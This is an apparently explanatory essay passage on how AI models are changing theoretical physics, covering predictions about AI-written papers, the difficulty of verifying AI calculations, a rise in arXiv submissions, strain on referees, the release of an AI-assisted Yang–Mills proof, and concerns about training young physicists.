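Schwartz has moved furthest from step-by-step checking. Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that at a March 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, Schwartz showed a slide reading "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." By autumn he was predicting that AI would write papers from start to finish, including most of the creative steps, by the summer of 2027, and that a year later physicists would no longer understand what it was doing. If he is right, experts will soon be unable to check AI's calculations step by step.

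There is good evidence for part of this view. The best language models found nearly all the planted errors in Nusrat's radiation calculations, and GPT-6 Astra outperformed the experts on their own problems. If machines make fewer mistakes than people and also find more of them, experts may do better to spend their time choosing what to calculate, which Sous considers the hardest part of physics.

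The reaction to the Yang–Mills proof supports Sous on that point. Huxiu reported that most physicists were lukewarm because they had always assumed the theory made sense. Karch wrote that the proof tied up loose ends for people with fussy mathematical standards and that no physicist cared.

Raju also hopes that AI will give physicists more time to think. He said in a recent talk that they have long been taught to "shut up and calculate" and may now be able to stop and reflect. He expects AI to do the calculating and people the thinking for at least a few months, and doesn't know what comes after. Neither Sous nor Raju argues that experts can stop checking. Sous writes that in longer research projects agents still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

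The more serious objection is that in much of physics, nothing can certify the answer. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that nobody can provide a machine-verified certificate for the correct theory of quantum gravity. Observing the quantum effects of gravity directly would take an accelerator about a million billion times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider.

On 25 November 2026, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a new proposal for quantum gravity. Several of its calculations and proofs came out of months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens. Even if Lean confirmed every proof in such a paper, as it could in principle, the theory could still be wrong about nature. Someone has to judge whether its assumptions are plausible, and the AI can't be trained to make that judgment by comparing its output with a known answer.

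Machine checkers may also be biased towards familiar ideas. In spring 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google told physicists that they are at their best when they are not giving the consensus answer, something he thought language models couldn't do at all (APS News, 2026). "At all" now seems too strong, but some language models still replace a correct result with a better-known one, as Kimi K3 did with a conserved charge. A checker that did the same would reject an unusual result because it was unfamiliar.

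### More papers than anyone can read

A calculation now costs far less to produce than to check. GPT-6 Astra solved Raju's problems for a few dollars each. In a post on 4gravitons, von Hippel estimated that a significant next step in a theoretical physics research programme had cost about $1,000 in AI use.

From January to October 2026, arXiv received about 30 percent more papers in theoretical high-energy physics than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, submissions had never grown by more than 8 percent in a year. AI is the likely cause, although a count of papers can't prove it.

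If the same number of referees receive 30 percent more papers, they have 23 percent less time for each one. The two hours the BMJ's reviewers spent on a paper would shrink to about 90 minutes. The referees also write these papers, so they have their own agents' output to check.

Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are poorly written but probably scientifically sound. Nobody has read enough of them to be sure. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the situation to an endless buffet, where even the best food is more than anyone can digest. Later readers have often found errors that referees missed, but they can do so only in papers they read.

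The Yang–Mills committee faced the related question of whether to release unchecked AI-written material. It withheld the proof at first, which annoyed a lot of people. Douglas and colleagues still think that a short, fixed delay is useful, because experts can then publish a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. Their check had also shown that the earlier work behind the construction was not properly credited. However, they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, and called for physicists to discuss the question openly.

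### Learning to check without calculating

Every position in this debate relies on people who can recognise a wrong assumption or a suspicious result, and physicists have traditionally learned to do that by calculating. Karch said that once someone has worked through enough routine problems, the concepts behind them become clear. He doesn't see how young physicists can skip that stage if AI does all the routine work.

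This kind of experience led Schwartz to doubt a ln 3 and Nguyen to doubt the size of a curve before either had redone the calculation. A student who has only read an agent's finished derivations may see nothing odd in a leftover ln 4π.

Experience doesn't always help, as Schwartz's trouble with the factorization formula shows. The concern about lost skills is also based mostly on established physicists' memories of their own training. Students might learn to judge calculations in other ways, such as by looking for planted errors or testing an agent's results in limiting cases, but it would take years to find out whether that works equally well.

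Universities have to decide sooner than that. Responding to Schwartz's account of working with Claude, Natelson pointed out that university research also exists to educate people, and doubted that the need to train experts was over. Harlow told Kagan-Kans that the old way of doing physics by long calculation is probably finished or soon will be, and that he isn't sad about it. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now because he wants to see what kind of field they would be entering.
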